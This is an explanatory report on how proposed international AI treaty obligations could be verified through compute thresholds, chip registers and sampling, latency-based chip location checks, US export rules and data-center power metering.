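# Which AI Treaty Obligations Can Be Checked by Compute Accounting and Chip Mechanisms Alone

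## The obligations proposed and what it takes to check them

An AI treaty is an agreement between states to limit how they, and the companies under their jurisdiction, develop or use artificial intelligence. Researchers and campaign groups have published several drafts since 2025. These would variously limit how many specialised chips a state holds, where it keeps them, how much computation goes into a new model, what research people may do, and what abilities a finished model may have. The states that matter most are rivals and do not take each other's word, so each limit needs a method of verification, a way for one state to check that another is keeping its promise. The methods differ as much as the limits do. An inspector with a list can count the chips in a hall, but deciding whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon takes quite different skills.

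The verifier is the party that checks compliance, and the prover is the party under inspection. In a treaty between the United States and China, each country would be both. A prover declares some of its activity by reporting sites, chips or training runs to the verifier, and it may hide the rest. The verifier must therefore test whether the declarations are true and also search for undeclared activity, because a state could comply at every declared site and break the treaty at a secret one. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, notes that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside oversight.

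### Chips, operations and training

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built to train and run AI models. This work consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part. Each such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The best-known AI chip, the H100 from the American company Nvidia, can perform 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Because data centers contain chips of many makes, treaty drafters convert hardware into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same performance.

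Training is computation that changes a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers first pre-train a model on very large datasets to build general ability, then adapt it in post-training. Inference is computation that uses a finished model, for instance to answer a question. The same chips can do both, so if a treaty forbids large training runs but permits inference, the verifier has to tell which of the two the chips are being used for.

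Much of what follows relies on the capacity bound, which is the most operations a set of chips could have performed on any workload. It equals the number of chips times their speed times the seconds they ran, and calculating it requires no access to the prover's software. Real workloads stay below this bound because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

### What the drafts would require

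*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty with commentary, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit whose researchers argue that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could lead to human extinction. The treaty would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a Coalition Technical Body would handle day-to-day verification.

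The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training above 10²³ FLOP. It counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Between 10²² FLOP and these ceilings, a developer may train only with permission. Below 10²² FLOP there is no oversight. The 10²⁴ ceiling is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of that year. The draft limits post-training separately because developers have already released the parameters of many older models openly. No treaty can stop people from using those models, though it might stop people from improving them on a large scale.

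To get permission for a run in the middle band, a state must report it in advance and provide all training code, all training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on the Technical Body's whitelist. The Technical Body may ask for copies of the model at intermediate stages, and it may order a pause if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

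Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a finished model can do. They chose to limit operations because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training, while operations are comparatively easy to define and measure. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as an example of how a numerical limit avoids disputes over what a qualitative one means. Their definition of FLOP also closes a loophole. Chips perform 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones, and a developer might argue that two 8-bit operations should count as one 16-bit operation. The draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher.

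A second group of obligations concerns the chips themselves. The draft defines a covered chip cluster as a set of AI chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s. The chips form a set if they stand in one place, exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a task together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own a covered cluster. Each state must:

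- move every covered cluster into a declared facility, open to inspection, within 120 days;
- hand over a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days;
- give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and wait for approval;
- count broken or surplus chips as working ones until the Technical Body certifies their destruction.

The limit on cluster size is meant to protect the limit on training. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of the chips' top speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. On that assumption, 16 H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP each second and reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. An owner of a cluster this size, small enough to escape monitoring, would need two years to break the main prohibition at 10²⁴ FLOP. The commentary does not calculate the time needed to reach the post-training limit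 of 10²³ FLOP, but on the same assumption it is 73 days. Someone with an openly released model could therefore exceed that limit in 73 days without owning a cluster that the treaty covers. The commentary mentions 8 H100-equivalents as a possible stricter limit on clusters, which would increase the time to about 146 days.

Other drafts set different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that four specify thresholds, while the rest cover verification methods without setting numbers. The four are the MIRI draft and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table gives the figures as Koopmanschap and Barten report them. The H100 equivalents come from dividing by 989 trillion FLOP/s.

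| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Processing speed prohibited above | Processing speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (post-training: 10²³) | 10²² FLOP | none | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
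| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

The proposed compute ceilings differ by up to a factor of a thousand. This is partly because of disagreement about how much compute makes a model dangerous, which inspectors cannot resolve. The ceiling also determines how small a cluster of chips a verifier must be able to find. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a violator who wants to finish within a year needs about 32 H100s to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, about 320 to exceed 10²⁵, and about 32,000 to exceed 10²⁷. At 2025 prices, 32 H100s cost about a million dollars and 32,000 cost about a billion. A lower ceiling gives more protection against a model that turns out to be dangerous, but much smaller sites can violate it.

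A limit on speed also sets the minimum time needed to reach a limit on total compute. Hardware running continuously at Aguirre's speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would reach his training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days. At Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, it would take a little over three years. A verifier that could confirm that no linked group of chips exceeds this lower limit would have most of the assurance it wants about training before examining any runs.

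Plan A proposes a deal with a different purpose. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that had earlier written the widely read scenario AI 2027, published the plan in July 2026. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040*, the announcement of the plan, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the core of the plan as a verified deal between the two countries to ban runaway intelligence explosions, feedback loops in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, ever faster.

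The ban, as worded, names a process but gives no quantity, so somebody would have to translate it into limits on chips, operations or experiments before an inspector could check it by counting. Plan A also relies heavily on openness and would require AI companies to reveal much more of their research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a forum post, explains that if countries can see what is going on in each other's laboratories, each can keep its own regulator, and the regulators can negotiate until their rules match. Without that view, a regulator can impose only coarse rules, and the post gives a cap on compute as an example. The post doesn't mention that coarse rules also require the prover to reveal less. A state that guards its laboratories as military secrets may accept a cap on chips long before it lets visitors read its code.

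Governments are far from agreeing to any of these obligations. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on what Washington now calls "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also include a channel for AI incidents. At their summit in Shenzhen in November, the two countries' leaders promised more cooperation on AI but made no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. They also reached an understanding on human control of military AI, but it appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. None of these announced terms obliges either country to limit or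 declare any chips, though IFP, an American think tank, has urged Washington to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

### Three levels of checking

These obligations differ in what the verifier must be able to do to reach a verdict. This matters because states may act on the verdict. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the MIRI draft allows states to respond to a project to build superintelligence with sanctions and, if other methods fail, with narrow cyber and military operations against the facilities. A government considering such steps will want to reach the finding with its own people and show allies how it did so. If the check requires a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day), the verifier must have such a model and trust it, which conflicts with the treaty's purpose of restraining these models.

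A Level 1 check needs only physical measurement, records, inspection and arithmetic. To check a chip register, for example, an inspector compares the serial numbers of the chips in the hall with those in the register. If the hall contains 40 chips and the register lists 32, the state has broken its obligation to keep an accurate register. The inspector can establish this without knowing what the chips compute.

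A Level 2 check needs expertise in machine learning, and perhaps small classifiers (programs trained to sort data into categories), but no frontier model. Checking compliance with the whitelist of training techniques falls at this level, because a competent engineer has to read the training code and recognise when a routine with an innocent-sounding name is an unlisted learning method.

At Level 3, the verifier must judge what a trained model can do. The power to pause a training run over worrisome capabilities depends on this kind of judgment. Evaluators have to test the partly trained model, decide whether it failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it was poorly prompted, and then decide how much ability is too much, and two honest teams might well disagree on these decisions.

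These three examples all come from one treaty draft, and the whitelist and the pause power are in the same article, so a level has to be assigned to each obligation rather than to the treaty as a whole. The wording of an obligation can change its level. For example, Scher and colleagues forbid post-training above a set number of operations, while Miotti and colleagues, as Koopmanschap and Barten summarise them, require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capability and set no numerical threshold. Both rules address the worry that people will improve existing models, but the second requires the verifier to find out what the modified model can do.

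The MIRI draft contains a more ambitious conversion of the same type. Its first article forbids states to develop superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Testing for that ability would be neither possible nor desirable, so the definitions create a presumption that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors can then check operations instead of purpose and future ability. Lawyers similarly treat possession of a large quantity of a drug as evidence of intent to sell it.

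Presumptions of this kind catch harmless projects that happen to be large and miss dangerous ones that happen to be small. To exempt harmless projects, Scher and colleagues would let the Technical Body allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. That is sensible policy, but it makes judgment necessary again. If a state claims the medical exemption for a very large model, the dispute shifts from the number of operations, which both sides can calculate, to the nature of the model, which takes Level 2 or Level 3 skills to assess.

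The level of checking that the training ceiling requires also varies. If a site's chips could not have performed 10²⁴ FLOP since the treaty began, arithmetic alone is enough. If they could have, the verifier must work out which operations belonged to which training run. This task, called attribution, may require more than arithmetic.

### What the levels leave open

The level of a check describes the skill needed to reach a verdict. A negotiator cannot infer from it whether the equipment for the check exists, whether the other state would have to let anyone in, or whether the obligation makes the world safer. Discussions of AI verification often conflate these four things, which can easily vary independently.

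*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes two ways to confirm where chips are. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras, and they could start immediately. The chips could also report their own location remotely. Both methods are Level 1 because the check consists of comparing a chip's location with a list. But on-chip features that hold up against a capable state do not exist yet. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues adopt an estimate published by others in 2024 that ideal solutions would take two to five years to develop, and they are not aware of much progress since then.

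The cooperation a check needs varies just as widely within a level. Inspectors who count chips need the prover's permission to enter, while satellites need no permission. Koopmanschap and Barten place two other methods in between: aircraft, which need access to the target state's airspace, and searches of electricity records, which need the help of its utilities. A state can therefore defeat a check that takes only bookkeeping skills by refusing entry, which is why the drafts make access a separate obligation.

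Whether an obligation reduces risk is a separate dispute, and the most heated one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to reach a given ability by a factor of three each year. If that trend held for five years after a treaty froze training at 10²⁴ FLOP, a lawful run could reach an ability that had required about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. The verifier could certify full compliance every year even as the limit became less protective. The draft responds with a procedure for lowering the thresholds and with restrictions on research. Plan A met the same objection on the day of the debate about it, when a commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that rules for giant clusters fail if researchers publish an algorithm that runs on modest hardware. Another participant called this overstated because the plan includes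 significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. How much compute limits can reduce risk depends largely on who is right about that, which accurate chip counts cannot settle.

Even the simplest obligation to verify may be impossible to check in practice. The rule that every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility requires only a Level 1 check once an inspector has found an undeclared cluster. In a few minutes, the inspector can read the labels, add up the capacity and look for the site on the list. Finding the cluster is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect sites above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents because of their large cooling plants, whereas 100 H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling outside. They add that the larger figure rests on a single analysis of public data and that intelligence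 agencies may do better, but reaching the 16-chip threshold would require an improvement by a factor of several hundred. Scher and colleagues themselves expect that threshold to be challenging, and for small sites they rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and the police. Those sources will reveal some hidden clusters but cannot give a rival government confidence that none remain, and a hidden cluster of just 32 H100s would be enough to break the 10²⁴ ceiling within a year.

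## Counting chips and confirming where they are

A verifier that cannot find small hidden clusters can instead try to prevent them by tracking every AI chip from the factory onwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centers. New techniques let chips at several sites train one model together, so a violator no longer needs one large, conspicuous building. Chips also come from very few suppliers, whereas data centers can be built almost anywhere.

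### Following a chip from factory to scrap

The central record is a register of chips, such as the one that the MIRI draft requires of each state. A complete register would follow a chip through six stages:

1. The factory that etches processors onto silicon wafers reports how many wafers it has used and how many working processors they yielded.
2. The packaging company joins each processor to its memory and gives the finished chip a serial number. The manufacturer also stores a secret key inside the chip. The register holds the matching public key, with which anyone can check that a signed message came from that chip.
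3. When the chip changes hands, seller and buyer both report the serial number, and their reports must agree.
4. The owner who installs the chip reports the building, the rack and the other chips connected to it.
5. Inspectors visit and compare the chips in the building with the entries.
6. The chip leaves the register only after inspectors have watched its destruction.

These records should account for every chip that left the packaging line as installed, in storage, in transit or destroyed. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium. Suppose a packaging company has produced 100,000 chips, and the register shows 91,000 installed, 6,000 in storage or in transit and 2,500 destroyed. The other 500 are missing. If they are H100s, they could reach the MIRI draft's training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days, based on the draft's assumptions about speed.

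The balance is only as accurate as its first number, which is easier to check because few companies make advanced chips and their parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging technique that the leading AI chips need, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A verifier can therefore compare records from separately owned companies. If a chip model carries six stacks of memory and the packaging company has received 600,000 stacks, it should have produced about 100,000 chips, less the rejects. To hide a batch, the packaging company would have to falsify its own books and persuade a memory supplier to do the same. It could also report good chips as rejects,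 so inspectors have to count the scrap.

China makes some AI chips at home, and its factories would also have to open their records to inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a stricter rule, under which any factory the verifier cannot track must halt production. They consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today, and expect it to remain so for some years, because such plants are so large and complex.

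Existing chips are much harder to count. Millions were shipped before any treaty, passed through resellers and cloud companies, and are now spread around the world. At least hundreds of thousands have no publicly known owner, and no supplier can reconstruct where each chip went. The verifier has to start with the chips that states declare when they join, then look for undeclared ones. If tracking of new chips works, the verifier has to do this only once, because no new chips can reach a hidden site afterwards. Any hidden chips would then slowly wear out, although better algorithms would make each remaining one more useful.

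### Inspecting a sample

Reading every serial number in a large data center is slow, but inspectors can avoid most of that work by checking a random sample. Suppose 1% of a site's 10,000 registered chips are missing. A randomly chosen chip is present with probability 0.99, so the probability that 300 such chips are all present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. Inspectors who check 300 chips therefore have about a 95% chance of detecting that at least one is missing. In general, if a share *p* of the chips is missing and inspectors check *n* of them, the probability of detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The formula assumes that inspectors might pick the same chip twice, which they would not do in practice, so their actual chances are slightly better.

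One percent of 10,000 chips is 100, but a violator needs only about 32 H100s to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP within a year. If 32 chips are missing, a sample of 300 has only about a 62% chance of finding a gap. To reach 95%, inspectors must check about 900 chips, or 9% of the site. The same share applies to larger registers, so if 32 chips are missing from a state's register of a million, inspectors must check about 89,000.

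A higher ceiling makes it much easier to check for missing chips. At 10²⁷ FLOP, a violator would have to remove about 32,000 H100s. If that many were missing from a register of a million, a sample of fewer than 100 would include at least one missing chip with 95% probability. The choice of threshold therefore affects how many inspectors a treaty needs. Under a low ceiling, using cameras and seals to keep chips from leaving a building is probably better than taking ever larger samples.

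The calculation also depends on how inspectors choose and examine the chips. If the state learns in advance which chips they will check, it can move chips between halls before they arrive, so inspectors should draw the sample after the state has submitted its register and while all chip movement is halted. They must also confirm that each sampled chip is the one listed and that it works. Anyone can copy a label onto a broken chip, so a better test than reading labels is to send the chip a random number, have it sign the number with its secret key, and then give it a short calculation that only a working chip of that type could finish in time.

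American export law already uses samples for a different purpose, confirming chip performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers American export controls. Its rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters apply, case by case, for permission to sell certain chips to China. An independent laboratory in the United States must first confirm the performance of every shipment, and it may do so by testing a representative sample that it picks itself. For each product, the rule also lets a company ship to China and Macau at most half as much as it ships to American customers. Anyone with the two totals can check this limit, so it is a clear example of a Level 1 obligation.

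Inspectors who sample chips from a register cannot find chips that were never registered. They can catch unregistered chips at declared sites by also picking chips at random in the hall and looking for each one in the register. Neither check covers undeclared buildings, so a country could pass both while hiding a cluster of any size, unless production records showed that chips were missing.

### Timing a chip's reply

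Between visits, the chips can provide evidence of where they are. A server at a known place, often called a landmark server, sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server then checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. A chip's signed statement about its identity, location or activity is called an attestation.

No signal travels faster than light, and this one has to travel to the chip and back, so the distance to the chip is at most the speed of light times half the delay. Light covers 300,000 km per second in a vacuum, so a reply within one millisecond puts the chip at most 150 km away. In optical fiber, light travels at about two thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 100 km. A cautious verifier will use 150 km, since a prover could replace some of the fiber with radio links, where signals travel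 at nearly the full speed of light.

The result is an upper limit on the chip's distance, and it may be a loose one. Cables take detours, network equipment adds waiting time, and the chip needs time to produce its signature. Every extra millisecond adds 150 km to the radius, so a chip in the next street may appear to be anywhere within several hundred kilometres. These errors can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. A prover can increase them by delaying the chip's reply, but cannot make the chip seem closer. With several servers, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

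This holds only if the signing key exists only inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the method's main security problem. If someone extracts it, a small computer in the declared building can sign on behalf of a chip on another continent. Without the key, that computer would have to forward each question to the distant chip, and the answer would arrive too late. Today's chips probably cannot keep a key secret from a state that owns them and has good laboratories.

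The verifier must also be able to trust the servers, because whoever controls a server can misreport its position or clock readings. A short delay requires a nearby server, so the United States would need servers in China to check chips deep inside the country, and China would need servers in the United States. Each side would want to guard its own servers and inspect the other's. Hosting these servers would be politically similar to hosting inspectors, although a few servers can cover many data centers.

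Even when both conditions hold, a radius of 100 or 150 km is only precise enough for some obligations. An export control needs to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in Beijing, which this radius can do. But it is too wide to separate Singapore from the Malaysian data centers just across the strait, or a declared hall from a warehouse on the other side of town. The MIRI draft requires chips to stay in particular buildings, so checking compliance has to rely mainly on cameras and inspectors. A server in the same building could in principle narrow the radius to 1.5 km by requiring a reply within 10 microseconds, but that leaves the chip almost no time to sign.

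### Location checks in practice

So far, interest in these methods has come mainly from efforts to stop smuggling, since the United States restricts which AI chips may go to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) compares three ways of confirming a chip's location that BIS, exporters or auditors could introduce within about a year. On-site inspections are effective but expensive. Video tours cost less, but the company could stage them or feed in synthetic video. Delay measurements are relatively cheap, give nearly current information and use attestation functions that chips already have. Avellar suggests using them as a first line of detection, followed by a video tour or a visit when something looks wrong. Keeping costs low matters because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency for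 2027, but Avellar does not expect that to be enough.

A period of one year is hard to reconcile with the MIRI draft's estimate that ideal on-chip solutions would take two to five. The difference comes mostly from which opponent the mechanism has to stop. Avellar argues that a mechanism is already useful if it makes evasion more costly, which is true against a smuggler who must earn a profit on each chip. But the opponent in a treaty may be a government willing to spend millions to extract a few dozen keys. Export controls are a good place to try out the servers, software and procedures, but success against smugglers would be little evidence of how well the keys resist a state.

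Nvidia has built software of this type. Reuters reported in December 2025 that it would be optional for customers, would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and would be available first on Blackwell chips. The software helps an owner keep track of a large stock of chips. As it stands, it would not satisfy a treaty, because the owner decides whether to run it and one American company operates the servers.

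The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would direct BIS to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. According to Mondaq (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it with overwhelming support, and a companion version went into the Senate's annual defense authorization bill. As of autumn 2026, it had not become law. The American chip industry opposes it. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) rejected "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that a hasty mandate could undermine trust in American chips. The association's members want to keep their foreign customers, which is a reason to discount the warning somewhat, but nobody has yet shown that the mechanisms work against a determined state. The Act would also cover only exports, while a treaty partner would ask for the same evidence about chips inside the United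 States.

### The threshold of 12 million

Location is only part of what governments want to know. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes a case that a location check would miss, in which an American chip stays lawfully in a foreign data center while a customer in a restricted country rents its computing power over the internet.

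The United States extended its export controls to such arrangements through an interim final rule (BIS, 2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026 while the agency was still collecting comments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Data centers that already provided this much access have 90 days to obtain a license.

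TPP measures the top speed of a chip in a way that takes account of the precision of its arithmetic. The official definition is in a technical note to entry 3A090 of the American control list. One takes the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If the result differs between number formats, the highest one counts. For the H100:

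989 trillion operations per second × 16 bits = 15,824 TPP

At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, but the numbers are half as long, so speed multiplied by bit length is practically the same. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by quoting the speed in a different format, and the MIRI draft's definition of FLOP has the same purpose. Dividing 12 million by 15,824 gives 758 chips. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* reports TechCrunch's estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same computing speed.

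The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted customers receive, not to the size of the data center. A chip count is still enough for a small site. A site with 700 H100s and no links to other sites cannot break the rule, whoever its customers are. At a site with 50,000, the verifier also needs customer records. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data center checks who owns its customers, and to treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. Tracing owners through shell companies takes a lot of work, but it is still a Level 1 task because an accountant can do it without knowing anything about AI.

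Two features of the rule complicate the counting. It adds up the capacity of linked data centers, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, and companies will argue about which sites those are. The MIRI draft avoids part of this argument by setting a fixed connection speed. The American rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose which products or posts people see, but Legal 500 notes that the exemption does not cover systems that incorporate generative models. When a company claims this exemption, somebody has to examine what software its chips run, so the rule then requires a Level 2 check as well as counting.

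The threshold would be a poor substitute for a treaty limit on training. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, 758 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days but would take about 42 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the ceiling in two of the other proposals.

An earlier American rule came closer to a treaty limit on how many chips a state may hold. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) reports that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave most countries that were neither close allies nor embargoed a default allocation of 790 million TPP each. That is about 50,000 H100s. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the rule of November 2026 formally rescinded it. Still, the Diffusion Rule shows that drafters can write a national ceiling in a unit that applies to every make of chip, so a verifier with a good register can check compliance by adding up the chips'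 TPP.

### Where the count goes wrong

Chips have no power during shipping and warehousing, so they cannot sign anything, and Avellar finds that delay measurements reveal little until they are installed. The verifier can instead count the chips at departure, seal the container, and count them again on arrival. The MIRI draft requires notice and approval before every move, so the verifier would know when to expect them. A theft on the way would then come to light within days or weeks, although the second count would not show where the chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten note that taking chips in transit becomes easier as the number a violator needs falls. Thirty-two H100s fill only four standard servers, which would fit in a van.

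Resale causes a different problem, because a chip can change owners without moving. One company may buy another and its data centers, or a cloud provider may sign a new tenant. The American rule applies to such changes of use after export, and Morrison Foerster adds that it applies even if the current holder took no part in the original sale. In a treaty between states, the owner matters less if inspectors have access to every large site. But a national cap on chips has to specify which country's total a chip counts toward. If a Chinese company owns a data center in Malaysia, the chips could count as Chinese, Malaysian, or both. Any of these rules would work, but if the treaty doesn't choose one, both states may leave the chips out. The host country's records will be essential whichever rule is chosen. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose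 their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

New types of chip can fall outside the definition of which chips to count. American law places a chip in its strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 can also qualify if it has enough performance per square millimetre, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Any such threshold encourages companies to design chips that fall just below it. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, has a TPP of only about 2,400, but its fast memory makes it better at running finished models than that number suggests. A register that left out such chips would miss a good deal of useful capacity, since 107 H20s match the computing speed of 16 H100s.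 The November rule does not change the technical limits, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

Drafters can respond by measuring more than one property. The January 2026 rule, for example, limits memory speed as well as TPP. They can also reverse the burden of proof. Under American rules, factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced processors belong to the strictest category unless one of several exceptions applies (BIS 2026, April notice). Some of these exceptions depend on whether the government has approved the designer. A treaty could similarly keep every advanced processor in the register until its maker shows that it is unsuitable for AI. This would burden makers of chips for phones and cars, but inspectors could start counting a new design before lawyers had classified it. A state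 will accept such a presumption only if a neutral party decides the exceptions, because otherwise its rival could obstruct its whole electronics industry.

Consumer chips are the hardest case. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude them from their analysis, along with the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, and leave open whether they could produce a violation. Judged by nominal speed, consumer chips could contribute to one. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,300, a third of the H100's, so 48 of these cards equal the 16 H100s at which the MIRI draft's controls begin. A violator training large models would lose much of that speed because the cards have small memories and slow connections. But shops sell them singly to anyone, without recording serial numbers in a register. A treaty could require retailers to report bulk purchases, but a state could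 still collect the cards through many small buyers, and inspectors would learn of the cluster only by finding the room that houses it.

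## Power draw and the search for undeclared data centers

AI chips need a large and steady supply of electricity, and nearly all of it turns into heat that the operator has to remove. At a declared site, meters can show whether consumption stays below a limit in megawatts (MW). Elsewhere, cooling equipment and unusual electricity use can lead investigators to an undeclared site. Metering takes little skill, but the search has to cover every large building in a country, and it fails if the site is small enough.

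### Metering a declared site

The drafts with numerical thresholds limit operations or processing speed, but a treaty could also limit the electric power each site draws. Inspectors would then meter every line that supplies the site, including those from on-site generators. Suppose the limit is 10 MW, the grid supplies 8 MW, and on-site gas turbines supply another 4 MW. The site draws 12 MW and breaks the limit, although the utility's records show only 8 MW.

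On-site generation is a practical concern. Some operators start with their own power plant so that they can open sooner, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute tracks large data centers from public evidence. American operators need air quality permits for gas turbines and diesel backup generators, so inspectors in the United States could compare the machines they see with public permit files.

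The prover owns the wiring, so both sides must trust the meter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes power meters among the sensors that states could add to existing data centers, but it lists designing suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures among the unsolved problems. It proposes using the meters to compare a site's consumption with the work it has declared. That is harder than checking a limit in megawatts, which only requires the meter to give a correct total.

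Part of that total goes to fans, pumps, lighting and losses in power supplies. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a site's total power divided by the power its computing equipment draws (IT power). Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025, while Epoch AI assumes 1.2 at peak load for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. A site that draws 10 MW has about 9.2 MW for computing at a PUE of 1.09, but only 7.1 MW at 1.4. A limit on total power favors operators with efficient cooling, which a limit on IT power would avoid, but inspectors would then need meters inside the building, and the operator could dispute which cables supply computers and which supply fans.

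The treaty must also define a site. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center if they have the same owner or operator and are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. Without a similar rule, a company could divide a 30 MW data center into three buildings with separate meters.

### From megawatts to chips

A power limit restrains AI only because it limits how many chips can run. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts (kW), and about as much again goes to its share of the other server parts, the network switches and the cooling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* likewise puts the power draw of a whole data center at roughly twice that of its chips. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts (MW) alone and about 150 MW as a working cluster.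 Koopmanschap and Barten assume a round 1 kW per H100, so 10 MW would run 10,000 chips. On the higher estimates, it would run only about 7,000.

A verifier who wants an upper bound on the number of chips running at full power should leave out the overhead. At 0.7 kW per chip, ten megawatts could run about 14,000 H100s. More chips could run at reduced power, and any number could be switched off, so power metering can complement the chip register but can't replace it.

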